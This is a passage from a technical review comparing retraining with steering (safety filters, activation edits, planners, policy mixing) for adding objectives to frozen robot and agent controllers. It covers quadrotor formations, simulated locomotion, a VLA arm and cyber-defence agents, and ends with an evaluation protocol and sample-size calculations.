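The experiment does not test an ordinary controller with a filter added afterwards, which is the case that matters most to an operator with a finished controller.

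### Adding the filter before or after training

A filter makes the smallest correction needed at each moment, which may not be the best one for the task. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route goes through a gap that is too narrow under a new distance limit. The filter stops the robot at the gap while the frozen controller keeps commanding it forwards, so the robot stays within the limit but never delivers the parcel. A controller trained with the filter in place would get no reward for being stopped at the gap and could learn to take another route.

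Yun and colleagues measured this effect on the quadrotor loop. When they added the filter only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than with a controller trained with the filter. When they removed the filter from the controller trained with it, no episode was safe.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested the timing of the filter in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to cause these failures. It then trains the game controller with this filter on and keeps it on during play. They compared S2C with several other methods, including a controller trained with a reward penalty for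 violations. They also tested that controller with the S2C filter added after training.

| Controller | Equal game: safe | Equal game: won | Attack and defence: safe | Attack and defence: won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 75.9% | 52.8% | 68.9% | 51.4% |
| Reward penalty, filter added afterwards | 89.2% | 53.5% | 76.6% | 41.6% |
| S2C | 90.0% | 76.5% | 87.9% | 77.5% |

In the equal game, adding the filter made the penalty-trained controller almost as safe as S2C but hardly changed how often it won. A violation loses the game, so preventing violations should have increased its wins, and the filter's interventions must therefore have lost it about as many games as they saved. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the controller repeatedly issuing unsafe commands that the filter had to override. In the attack-and-defence game, the interventions lowered its win rate by about ten points.

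S2C still broke a safety rule in about a tenth of its games, because its filter is a learned approximation. Against a human opponent, a real robot with S2C succeeded in 7 of 10 trials as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender, compared with 3 and 4 for the penalty-trained controller. The researchers did not test that controller with a filter on the real robot, so these trials don't show how much the timing mattered.

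Zhang and colleagues also removed the filter from the controller's training and added it only at run time. On the moving-point task, return fell from −220.64 to −230.45 and safe episodes from 100 to 97.5 per cent. On a task in which a simulated car follows a circle between walls, return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 and safe episodes from 100 to 98.4 per cent. Each version had only three training runs, and results on the car task varied widely. The filter also learned from the unfiltered controller's behaviour, which may have made the filter worse.

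In experiments, new controllers trained through a finished filter got nearly the same results as controllers trained together with the filter. An engineer can therefore build a filter once and reuse it, as long as the robot and the safety limit stay the same.

Adding a filter afterwards sometimes reduces performance only slightly, as it did in the same study for a simulated humanoid that walked near protected areas. A barrier filter adjusted the desired walking speed and direction before they reached the frozen controller. Safe episodes rose from 80.4 to 99.7 per cent, while return fell only from 2,428 to 2,362. A controller trained with Zhang and colleagues' learned filter achieved 99.95 per cent safe episodes and a return of 2,365.

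The barrier filter probably worked so well because the controller had already learned to walk at many speeds and in many directions. The adjusted speed commands were similar to those it had followed in training, whereas changes to individual joint commands might have made the robot lose its balance. If a base controller accepts speed commands, filtering them is an easy first thing to try.

### When filtering costs nothing

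Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that training with a filter need not lower the best achievable performance. Call a state recoverable if some controller could keep the robot safe from there forever. An action is safe if it is certain to leave the robot in a recoverable state. A *perfect filter* meets two conditions:

- It always outputs a safe action.
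- It leaves every safe action unchanged.

The theorem applies to a controller trained with a perfect filter in place. If the controller's return is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in that filtered setting, then running it through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of that achieved by the best controller that never breaks the limit. The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in a recoverable state, that rewards are bounded, and that the robot's dynamics, the reward and the filter don't change over time.

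Every filtered controller acts safely, so none can earn more than the best safe controller. The best safe controller passes through the filter unchanged, so its return is the same with or without the filter. The highest return achievable with the filter is therefore equal to that of the best safe controller.

The wall filter does not meet the second condition. If the robot can stop instantly, it could safely drive at 1.0 metre per second for another fiftieth of a second, which would bring it only 2 centimetres closer to the wall. The filter still slows it to 0.6 metres per second, so the theorem does not rule out a loss of performance.

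The theorem also does not apply to a controller that was trained without the filter. With such a controller, the delivery robot could stand at the narrow gap forever, even if its filter were perfect.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. It prevented every violation during training, in all five runs of both tasks. With this filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered soft actor-critic, where a violation ended the episode. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety instead of simulating the outcome, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods did.

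## Direct comparisons of training again and steering

A fair comparison would add the same objective to one base controller by retraining and by steering, then measure performance on both the new objective and the original task. Tharwat and colleagues ran side-by-side tests of this kind, but their robots had to learn new tasks, whereas a robot given an added objective has to pursue it while still doing its original task.

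### Formation flight by both routes

Das and colleagues tried three ways of making each group of four quadrotors hold a square with half-metre sides. They steered the frozen controller with CLAE, which edits its activations; fine-tuned the controller's weights; and trained a new controller from scratch. All three methods used the same formation reward and number of simulated steps.

| Controller | Formation error | Episodes without collision | Robots at goal |
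|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Trained from scratch | 4.715 | 0% | 0% |
| Steered with CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

Steering removed 69 per cent of the base controller's formation error, while fine-tuning removed 29 per cent, leaving an error of about 10 centimetres on a half-metre side. The controller trained from scratch never learned to fly safely.

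Fine-tuning also reduced performance on the original task more. The share of robots reaching their goals fell by almost 11 percentage points, and collisions explain only part of this. Even if all eight robots had crashed in every episode with a collision, collisions would account for only 6.5 per cent of the robots. At least another 4.5 per cent must have ended too far from their goals without hitting anything.

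The published goal distances, which seem to favour fine-tuning, are probably a copying mistake. The results table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of an episode as 0.199 metres for the fine-tuned controller and 0.281 metres for the steered one. However, 0.199 is also the fine-tuned controller's formation error, and two other rows have the same number in the distance and formation error columns. The paper's text repeats the formation errors but not the distances.

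### How fair the formation test was

The fine-tuned controller was trained on the reward that Das and colleagues had written for the steering module. An engineer would normally use the original reward plus a new term. The steering reward has terms for reaching the goal and avoiding crashes, but none of the original penalties for spinning, tilting, using a lot of thrust or coming too close to a neighbour. A frozen controller keeps the behaviour it learned from those penalties. Fine-tuning could gradually remove that behaviour without lowering the reward, and the controller trained from scratch was never trained with those penalties.

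The result for training from scratch is weak evidence because Das and colleagues do not state how many training steps they allowed. The base controller took about a billion steps. If the new controller had far fewer, it had to learn to fly, avoid obstacles and hold a square formation in a fraction of the steps that the base controller needed for the first two.

They chose the reward weights in preliminary trials of the steering module and report no similar search for fine-tuning. Different weights might have helped fine-tuning, but the choice of weights probably doesn't fully explain why it did worse. A badly chosen weight usually improves one outcome at the expense of another, whereas the fine-tuned controller did worse than the steered one on both formation and collisions.

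The learning curves suggest unstable training as another cause. Fine-tuning began well and then got worse as training went on, which Das and colleagues attribute to forgetting. But forgetting usually affects skills that the current reward doesn't measure, and the formation reward covered the square, the goal and crashes. A decline on that objective therefore points at least as much to unstable training as to forgetting. The updates may have been too large or the critic's initial predictions poor. An engineer who saw such a curve would lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier saved version, but the published comparison uses only the final version. The paper also doesn't mention any of the remedies for forgetting that Wołczyk and colleagues tested, such as replay.

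The fine-tuned controller may not have had the same information as the steering module, either. The steering module received data on all three teammates. The base controller lacks this data, and the paper doesn't report whether the fine-tuned controller received it. If it didn't, some of its remaining error was unavoidable.

Das and colleagues ran this comparison only for formation, not for velocity tracking or camera avoidance. They don't report how much the results vary between training runs, or any real flights with the fine-tuned controller. The test is good evidence that steering can add a demanding objective with little loss in navigation performance. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because it shows only that plain fine-tuning performed poorly with a reward designed for something else.

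### Planning compared with training on both rewards

Wang and colleagues gave retraining better conditions. Their planner, Residual-MPPI, steers a frozen controller by testing small changes to its actions in a learned model of the robot. For comparison, they trained controllers with soft actor-critic on the sum of the original and add-on rewards, and treated the results as an upper bound on what steering could achieve.

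The new objectives were to keep one joint near a fixed angle (HalfCheetah and Swimmer), move sideways as well as forwards (Ant) and jump higher (Hopper, a one-legged robot). In the table, the share of the gap closed is the planner's gain in total reward divided by the gain from retraining.

| Robot | Total reward: base, steered, retrained | Share of gap closed | Original reward: base, steered, retrained |
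|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,001, 1,936, 2,150 | 81% | 2,450, 2,179, 2,215 |
| Swimmer | −245, −60, −4 | 77% | 346, 276, 2 |
| Ant | 6,334, 6,847, 7,409 | 48% | 6,177, 5,985, 3,100 |
| Hopper | 7,253, 7,363, 7,825 | 19% | 3,575, 3,548, 2,935 |

Retraining gave the highest total score on every robot, but a controller can score well while behaving in a way nobody would want. The retrained Swimmer almost stopped swimming. It keeps its joint straight and its body still, which scores about zero, compared with −245 for the base controller. This is another example of the crowding-out problem, and calculating a motionless robot's score before training would have revealed it. Most operators would prefer the steered Swimmer despite its lower total, because it kept 80 per cent of its original reward while cutting the joint penalty by 43 per cent.

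Ant shows a similar difference. The retrained robot moved sideways at 4.31 metres per second but lost half of its original reward, while the steered robot moved sideways at 0.86 metres per second and kept 97 per cent. Which is better depends on how much the operator values sideways movement. The experiment used only one weighting, and a controller retrained with a smaller weight on the add-on reward might have matched the steered Ant on both measures.

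HalfCheetah is the clearest case for retraining. The retrained controller had a slightly higher original reward than the steered one and about a quarter of the joint penalty, so retraining is better however the two objectives are weighted.

On Hopper, steering raised the robot's average height only from 1.37 to 1.38, whereas retraining raised it to 1.49. Jumping higher probably requires a different way of hopping, which may be hard for the planner to find because it looks only eight steps ahead and searches close to the base controller's actions. It made much smaller random changes to those actions on Ant and Hopper, where it closed less of the gap, than on the other two robots. Searching more widely is not a simple fix, because Wang and colleagues found that smaller changes kept Hopper more stable and gave it a higher overall reward.

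Retraining used 4 million steps of experience, while the planner's model of the robot used far fewer. The paper gives 200,000 in most places but 2,000 in one sentence. Wang and colleagues did not report results for the fully retrained controller at 200,000 steps, but they did for a related method, the version of Residual Q-Learning that trains a new controller without the original reward. That method did worse than the unmodified base controller on three of the four robots after 200,000 steps, but it beat the planner on all four after 4 million.

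So the planner would have been the better choice for an operator with little data, and training for one with plenty. The planner also needs a lot of computation while the robot runs. On Hopper, it simulated 80,000 steps before every action.

The gap between the planner and Residual Q-Learning was sometimes much wider when the base controller was trained by imitation. On HalfCheetah, the planner raised the total from −971 to −415, while Residual Q-Learning with 4 million steps raised it to 2,112. The planner achieved 18 per cent of Residual Q-Learning's improvement on HalfCheetah, compared with 92 per cent on Swimmer.

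For the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, they compared the planner with a trained correction to the frozen controller's actions.

| Method | Laps of data | Lap time | Steps off the track per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | none added | 117.8 s | 93 |
| Planner, with updated model | about 2,100 | 122.9 s | 4.4 |
| Trained correction | over 80,000 | 130.0 s | 0.9 |
| Trained correction, stopped early | 2,000 | did not finish | did not finish |

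The trained correction stayed on the track better but drove cautiously down the middle, losing 12 seconds per lap, while the planner lost 5. Both methods leave the base controller's weights unchanged, so this compares two kinds of steering. Wang and colleagues had only the finished network, so they could not retrain it on its original reward.

### Carrying objects higher

Some objectives concern how a robot does a task it can already do. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) wanted a simulated robot arm to carry objects higher. The arm's controller was a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. They tested on ten tabletop tasks from LIBERO and trained on two of them, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting it on a plate.

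The measure averages the gripper's height while it carries the object, giving more weight to moments when the object is moving faster sideways. A robot that lifts a bowl and holds it still therefore gains nothing. During training, only successful attempts could earn a positive reward for height.

They steered the frozen model either by adding the word "high" to the instruction or by fixing 20 neurons associated with the word "up" at a value of 10 or 20. For the training comparison, they used an extreme form of low-rank adapter, a learned change to the model's weights that depends on only 8 to 384 numbers. They trained it either with a policy-gradient method, which favours the better of several attempts from the same starting position, or by evolutionary search, which tries random variations and moves towards the best ones.

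| Method | Change in carrying height | Success on the two trained tasks | Success on the eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 0 | 99% | 96% |
| "High" in the instruction | +2 mm | 100% | 96% |
| Neurons fixed at 10 | −7 mm | 88% | 63% |
| Neurons fixed at 20 | not measurable | 0% | 2% |
| 256 numbers, policy gradient | +65 mm | 93% | 54% |
| 256 numbers, evolutionary search | +127 mm | 92% | 24% |

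Both trained updates raised the bowl by several centimetres, and neither steering method did. The updates also carried over to a task that wasn't part of the training, putting the bowl on the stove, where the policy-gradient version lifted it 54 millimetres higher and succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

However, success on the eight other tasks fell from 96 per cent to 54 per cent with one method and to 24 per cent with the other. Training had adjusted only 256 numbers in a network of 7 billion parameters, so training a small number of parameters can still change behaviour a lot.

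Tcheng and Zhu recovered much of the loss without more training. If $W$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the learned change, they ran the robot with

$$W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

and lowered $\alpha$ from 1. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the policy-gradient update still raised the object by 32 millimetres, half its full effect, and success on the other tasks returned to 93 per cent. An engineer can therefore adjust a trained weight change after training, in the same way as the strength of a steering module, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the base controller.

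The number of trained parameters also affected this trade-off. With policy-gradient training, 256 parameters allowed a greater height than 128 at the same success rate on other tasks, but 384 mostly gave no further benefit. With evolutionary search, 96 to 128 parameters gave the best trade-offs. The exact ranking could change, because each setting had only one training run and the evolutionary search used more practice.

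The study does not show that changing weights works better than changing activations, because only the weight updates were trained on the reward for height, over thousands of attempts. Das and colleagues found a similar difference among activation edits, where a trained module held formation and a constant shift did not. To separate the effect of training from the effect of changing weights rather than activations, Tcheng and Zhu would have needed to test a steering module trained on the same reward. They did not do this, nor did they fine-tune the whole network or use a real robot.

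### The same comparison without bodies

Evidence from agents without bodies can help with that distinction, though it cannot show whether a robot would stay upright. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) compared trained weight changes with trained activation edits in a small grid world, chess and simulated football.

Their own method uses a reward to find one fixed vector, which it then adds to an activation $h$ at every step. The vector is

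$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)\big]$$

where $G$ is the return that followed action $a$ in observation $o$, and $b$ is a typical return for comparison. The gradient is the direction in which to change the activation to make that action more likely. Actions with good results pull the vector towards themselves, and actions with bad results push it away.

Suppose an agent at a fork goes up or down with equal probability, and a single number in its network, $h = 0$, controls the choice. Raising $h$ makes going up more likely. The gradient is 0.5 for going up and −0.5 for going down. If going up earns 1 and going down earns −1, with $b = 0$, the average over one example of each is $(1 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times (-0.5))/2 = 0.5$. Adding twice this average to $h$ raises the probability of going up from 0.5 to 0.73.

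Simpler steering methods take the difference between activations from good and bad attempts and add it to the agent's activations. At the fork this difference is zero, because the agent has the same observation, and so the same activation, whichever way it is about to go. The activations differ only after the agent chooses. In the grid world, three such methods left the agent's route almost unchanged.

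Poupart and colleagues then let four trained methods change behaviour by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1 from the base agent's choices. Two of them, fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter, alter weights. The other two, the fixed vector and ReFT, leave the weights frozen and alter activations. ReFT learns an edit that can vary with the activation.

| Measure | Base | Fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter | Fixed vector | ReFT |
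|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: probability of preferred route | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Chess: gain in log-probability of the right move | 0 | 0.382 | 0.378 | 0.403 | 0.378 |
| Football: completed passes per match | 6.0 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 16.0 |

Neither route was consistently better. In chess, where the objective was to find tactical moves of a particular kind, all four methods performed similarly. A gain of 0.403 makes the right move about 1.5 times as likely, and a gain of 0.378 about 1.46 times. The fixed vector came first with the chess network in the table, which imitates mid-level players, but last with a network that imitates weaker players. In football, a weight change and an activation edit did best, and fine-tuning did not improve passing. The low-rank adapter also changes weights, so changing weights cannot by itself explain why fine-tuning did not improve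 passing.

Equal allowances allow a comparison of the direction of each change, but they also remove a possible advantage of fine-tuning, its ability to move much further from the old behaviour when an objective requires it. In the grid world, fine-tuning had only three updates on one fixed batch of attempts. When Poupart and colleagues instead chose each method's strength by its results, fine-tuning had a larger lead. With the lower route as the target, the probability of taking it was 0.92 with fine-tuning and 0.83 with the fixed vector.

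The activation vectors for the three chess objectives took 1,152 stored numbers, compared with 663,552 for fine-tuning. With the vectors for forks, pins and skewers all active, the average gain doubled to about 0.80, but fine-tuning and the adapter gained just as much when combining the objectives. These three objectives all reward good tactics, and energy use and formation flight might not combine as easily.

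Football results also varied greatly from match to match. When Poupart and colleagues applied their method to other teams, it sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering one passing team towards passing, using examples from its own matches, reduced its completed passes from 70 to 28 per match.

For robots, a fixed vector has the same limitation as the constant shift in the quadrotor tests. It can encode a constant preference, such as passing more often, but not a correction that depends on the situation.

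### Cyber defence and text games

Two other studies of agents without physical bodies compare steering with something closer to ordinary reward shaping. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), an agent defends a simulated computer network. Its original reward covered only part of the network, and the new objective was to protect particular servers it left out.

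The steering method mixes the frozen agent's action probabilities with those of a hand-built policy that favours actions protecting the servers:

$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$$

This formula averages the probabilities, whereas the earlier tilting formula multiplies them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent in effect tosses a coin at every step to decide which policy to follow. The alternative was to train an agent with a bonus for protective actions.

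On the original network of 16 computers, training with the bonus worked better overall than steering. The trained agent took protective actions on about 91 per cent of steps and lost less of its original reward than a steered agent with similar protection. On the largest networks, which had up to 61 computers, the trained agent's share of protective actions fell towards zero, while the steered agents kept theirs. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare to learn from as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673.

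The steered agent's scores are less impressive than they look. The base agent took no protective actions and the hand-built policy took almost only protective ones, so a mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ should score about 0.5, and it scored 0.51. At $\alpha = 1$, the agent scored nearly 1 because it ignored the base agent. On larger networks, the steered agent's original reward also fell more steeply than the trained agent's. The study does show that a hand-written rule, if someone can write one, keeps working where a learned one may fail for lack of examples.

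The researchers also tried switching $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 only after an attack on one of the servers. This avoided the drawbacks of steering all the time, but it left the server unprotected until the agent detected the attack. The overall score was hardly better than with a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5.

An earlier study, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), applied the same averaging to agents that play text adventure games. The original reward was game points, and the new objective was to avoid harmful acts such as killing, stealing and deception. A classifier predicted which choices were harmful. The study compared these agents with one that had an "artificial conscience", which subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of harmful choices during training.

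| Agent | Game points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |

Steering reduced violations slightly more, but the trained agent kept 93 per cent of the base agent's points, while the half-steered agent kept 53 per cent. At $\alpha = 1$, the steered agent scored no better than random play. Earning points takes a series of choices that build on each other, and an agent that follows a different policy half the time often breaks the series. The agent trained with the penalty could learn routes through the game that avoided harmful choices and still scored.

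Steering did better when it targeted a single kind of harm. At $\alpha = 1$, killing fell to 50 on the same scale, compared with 102 for the trained agent. The two rows in the table cover slightly different tasks, because the steered agent's figures average over several versions, each aimed at a different kind of harm, while the trained agent had to avoid all of them at once.

In both studies, the steering method evaluated each action without considering its later consequences. The results are stronger evidence about this kind of steering than about steering in general, since $Q_R$, planners and trained modules all take those consequences into account.

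### The comparisons side by side

The table puts the robot studies before the agents without bodies.

| Study and objective | Result of training | Result of steering | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues: quadrotors in a square | Error 0.199, 93.5% of episodes without collision | Error 0.086, 98.5% | Fine-tuning used the steering reward, with no search over weights |
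| Wang and colleagues: four simulated robots | Highest total reward on all four | Closed 19 to 81% of the gap and kept more of the original task on three | One weighting, and far more data for training |
| Wang and colleagues: racing car | Correction: 0.9 steps off the track, 130.0 s per lap | Planner: 4.4 steps, 122.9 s | Neither method changed the base controller |
| Tcheng and Zhu: carrying height | 32 mm higher, 93% success on other tasks after scaling | No useful gain | Steering did not learn from the reward |
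| Poupart and colleagues: routes, chess, football (no body) | Fine-tuning best in the grid world, adapter best in football | Fixed vector best with one chess network | Equal limits on change, few fine-tuning updates in the grid world |
| Mujtaba and colleagues: cyber defence (no body) | Better trade-off on the small network, failed on large ones | Stable protection, larger loss of reward | Steering followed a hand-written rule close to the measure itself |
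| Mujtaba and colleagues: text games (no body) | 93% of points kept, violations down 35% | 53% of points kept, violations down 38% | Separate steered agents for each kind of harm |

None of these studies runs the comparison that an engineer with a finished robot controller would most want. For the quadrotors, this would mean comparing the steering module with a base controller fine-tuned on its original reward plus a formation term, using replay to protect its old skills. Both methods would get the same information about teammates, and each would be tested at several weights. Five weights with three training runs each would take 15 runs per method, or 30 in total. Plotting formation error against collisions for every run would show whether one method is better throughout or whether the better method depends on how tight the formation has to be.

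The comparison would also need results at several step budgets. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that the ranking can reverse between 200,000 and 4 million steps, so testing at a single budget could make either method look better.

Energy use, probably the most common added objective for walking robots, is missing from the table too. Issa and colleagues made a similar comparison, between their trained gait selector and a single controller trained on walking and energy together. But they had built the frozen walking controller to accept gait commands from the start, and an ordinary finished controller may not accept them.

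## How to choose a route and test the result

The published comparisons do not show which route suits a particular robot, so the engineer has to choose based on the kind of objective and the available tools, then test the result against a target set in advance.

### Set the target and the acceptable loss

Before choosing a method, the engineer and the operator should agree on a measure of the new objective, a target value, and the largest acceptable loss on the original task. For the quadrotor formations, they might ask for a formation error below 0.10 and accept a drop of at most 2 percentage points from the base controller's 99.5 per cent of episodes without a collision. The steered controller meets both conditions, with an error of 0.086 and 98.5 per cent of episodes without a collision. The fine-tuned controller meets neither, at 0.199 and 93.5 per cent. If the limit were half a point,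 both would fail, so anyone who set it after seeing the results could decide whether the steered controller passed.

The agreement should also cover cases where the two objectives conflict outright. In one simulated flight from Das and colleagues' camera-avoidance task, cameras covered so much of the room that the steered robots stayed completely out of view but some stopped short of their goals. Only the operator can decide whether that flight was a success.

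A single success rate is too coarse to evaluate a controller with an added objective. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding other measures, a statistical analysis, and a description of how the robot fails. These descriptions help expose a badly weighted reward term, such as one that leads a robot to save energy by hardly moving.

### Is it a limit or a preference?

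If the objective is a limit that must hold at every moment, the robot needs a safety filter, whichever route the engineer chooses for other objectives. The engineer should first add the filter to the frozen controller and count how often it intervenes. If the filter rarely intervenes and the robot still finishes its work, the controller doesn't need retraining. If the robot keeps getting stuck at the limit, the engineer should train the controller with the filter in place.

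A preference leaves both routes open, so the remaining questions matter more.

### Does the base controller ever do it?

The engineer should run the base controller at least a hundred times from varied starting positions and measure the new objective in each run. If some runs already meet the target, choosing among the controller's own actions is the option that takes the least work.

This works only if the controller produces different actions from the same position. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well two frozen controllers could follow a path that a user had sketched through a simulated maze. Each controller generated 32 paths, and the method picked the one closest to the sketch. One controller, a diffusion policy, generated varied paths, and its average distance from the sketch fell from 0.27 to 0.16 while collisions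 stayed at 1 per cent. The other generated nearly the same path every time, and its distance stayed at 0.26. Moving its starting point along the sketch didn't bring its paths closer either, and raised collisions from 16 to 35 per cent.

If the behaviour never appears, but the robot already makes the right kind of movement and only the timing or coordination is wrong, a trained steering module is worth trying. If the movement itself is missing, retraining is the better choice, and demonstrations can supply the movement. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to collect them. When a robot arm made a serious mistake, an operator returned the objects to their starting positions and demonstrated the whole task. The researchers then retrained the controller on these demonstrations between rounds of use.

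### Are the reward and a simulator available?

An engineer who has the original reward and a simulator can fine-tune on the old reward plus a new term while continuing to train on the old situations. If the original reward is missing, a steering module has the advantage, because the frozen controller keeps much of what it learned from that reward. Without a simulator, the engineer should prefer methods that need few training trials, such as scoring samples with a hand-written cost function, unless the robot can safely fail many times.

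A team with both may still have reason to steer. Das and colleagues report in their 2025 collision study that neither further training nor changes to the network had removed the quadrotor controller's remaining collisions.

### What access does the engineer have?

Each row of the table adds to the options above it.

| Access to the base controller | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
| Its inputs and final commands | Corrections to commands, a safety filter, adjusted speed or goal inputs |
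| Its samples, action probabilities or starting noise | Choosing among samples, reweighting, planning near its actions, noise steering |
| Its activations | Activation edits |
| Its weights, with the means to train them | Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters |

Training from scratch needs no access to the old controller, only a reward, a simulator and enough computing time.

You can rarely choose between editing activations and fine-tuning based on access alone. CLAE, the activation-editing method used for the formations, requires knowing the network's architecture and weights, so anyone who can use it can usually fine-tune too.

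### How much delay can the robot tolerate?

The quadrotors have 10 milliseconds for each decision, including reading their sensors and running the base controller. The module from the 2025 collision study fits easily within that limit. Das and colleagues report that its two networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters and add less than a millisecond per step on the quadrotor's own microcontroller.

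Sampling takes longer. Generating 32 candidate trajectories took about 13 milliseconds on the humanoid that Yi and colleagues steered. That would be too slow for the quadrotor, but the humanoid's planner had 50 milliseconds between plans. Larger batches took longer and brought little further improvement.

If the control loop has no time to spare, fine-tuning is the better route because it need not add delay. When measuring a module's delay, the engineer should look at the slowest steps as well as the average, since one late command can unbalance a robot.

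### Will the objective change again?

An operator whose preferences change every day needs a method that can use a new score without further training, such as choosing among samples. Retraining for a permanent objective only has to be done once. If the operator will keep adjusting the same few qualities, such as speed and body height, it may be worth training a controller that takes them as inputs.

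A trained module needs a separate training run for each new objective, which limits its flexibility. CLAE selects features from an autoencoder trained on the activations of one specific base controller, so if the supplier delivers a new version of that controller, the engineer will probably have to repeat the whole procedure.

### Combining the routes

A filter can enforce a limit while a retrained or steered controller handles preferences. An engineer can also fine-tune the controller for an objective that always applies and add modules for objectives that apply only sometimes.

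Steering can serve as a trial before retraining. If operators like the steered behaviour, the engineer can record it and train a new controller to imitate it, which removes the delay that steering adds. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for their slow sampling method but have not tested it.

Ankile and colleagues used both routes. They retrained the controller between rounds, and during use a critic chose among its proposed actions. On three real tasks, final success rates were 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with a standard method that only imitates human corrections. They also changed the starting positions for data collection, so the gain can't be attributed to the critic alone.

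### The test protocol

The following steps apply whether the engineer compares several methods or checks a single one against the base controller.

1. Draw the starting positions and surroundings at random from the conditions the robot will meet. Keep them out of training and tuning, and use the same ones for every method.
2. Give every method the same information and the same number of tuning attempts. Report the training steps and computing time for each.
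3. Train each learned version from at least three random seeds, and report every run. A thousand test episodes with one network measure that network precisely, but they do not show whether a second training run would work.
4. Test the base controller alone, then with the module attached but inactive. For the formations, the inactive module changed the error from 0.280 to 0.284 and the share of robots at their goals from 99.7 to 99.0 per cent, so the large improvement came from the edits.
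5. Repeat the test at several reward weights for retraining and several strengths for steering.
6. Add situations outside the training range, such as a heavier load, denser obstacles or a failed sensor.
7. Run the most promising versions on the real robot.

New starting positions may still fall within the training range. Yi and colleagues tested their humanoid on obstacle layouts it had not met in training, but drew them from the same range as the training layouts. In the examples they show, the closest training layout overlapped the new one by 84 to 90 per cent. Such a test can reveal memorisation, but it can't show how the robot would cope with a furnished room, and Yi and colleagues make no claim about that.

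Success also depends on how widely the starting positions vary. In simulations by Ankile and colleagues, one learning method reached 84 per cent success on a task when the range of starting positions was narrow and 0 per cent when it was wide.

### Compare curves instead of single settings

Steering a robot harder usually improves the new objective and harms the original task. Wang and colleagues found this in a toy kitchen, where a real robot arm was about to carry out one skill and a user tried to switch it to another by clicking on a point in the camera image or pushing the arm.

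| Steering | Robot did what the user wanted | Robot completed a valid skill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Weak guidance towards the point | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Repeated sampling towards the point | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Repeated sampling runs several denoising steps at each noise level, which keeps the movement closer to those the controller has learned. Pushing the arm gives the highest obedience, but the controller completes the most skills without steering, so measuring only one of these would hide the tradeoff.

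One badly chosen setting can also make a good method look useless. In a simulated block-stacking task, a robot guided throughout the denoising process went for the intended block in 86 per cent of trials but completed the movement in only 15 per cent. With guidance switched off for the later denoising steps, it went for the intended block in 83 per cent of trials and completed the movement in 84 per cent.

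The engineer should therefore plot two trade-off curves on one chart, with the new objective on one axis and original task performance on the other. One curve shows controllers retrained with different reward weights, and the other shows the frozen controller steered at different strengths. Many steering methods can change strength without further training, so their curve takes much less work to produce.

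The acceptable loss determines where on the chart to compare the two methods. Suppose the operator accepts a loss of 2 points, and at that loss steering saves 15 per cent of the robot's energy and retraining saves 25 per cent. Retraining is the better choice, even if steering saves more at a loss of half a point. The engineer should test the chosen setting again on new starting positions, because the best score among many settings is usually due partly to luck.

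### How many episodes are enough?

In the formation comparison, the base controller flew 99.5 per cent of 1,000 episodes without a collision, and the steered controller 98.5 per cent. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.995 \times 0.005}{1000} + \frac{0.985 \times 0.015}{1000}} \approx 0.0044$$

The difference of 0.01 is about 2.3 standard errors. Two equally good controllers would differ by 2 or more standard errors in only about 5 per cent of tests, so the drop is probably real. With 100 episodes each, the standard error would be 0.014, so the same difference would be only about 0.7 standard errors and could easily be chance.

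A drop of one percentage point in the share of collision-free episodes, from 99.5% to 98.5%, triples the share with a collision, from 5 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. A team that flies 200 missions a day would go from about one mission with a collision per day to three. To detect a drop of this size in four out of five tests, the engineer needs roughly 1,550 episodes per controller.

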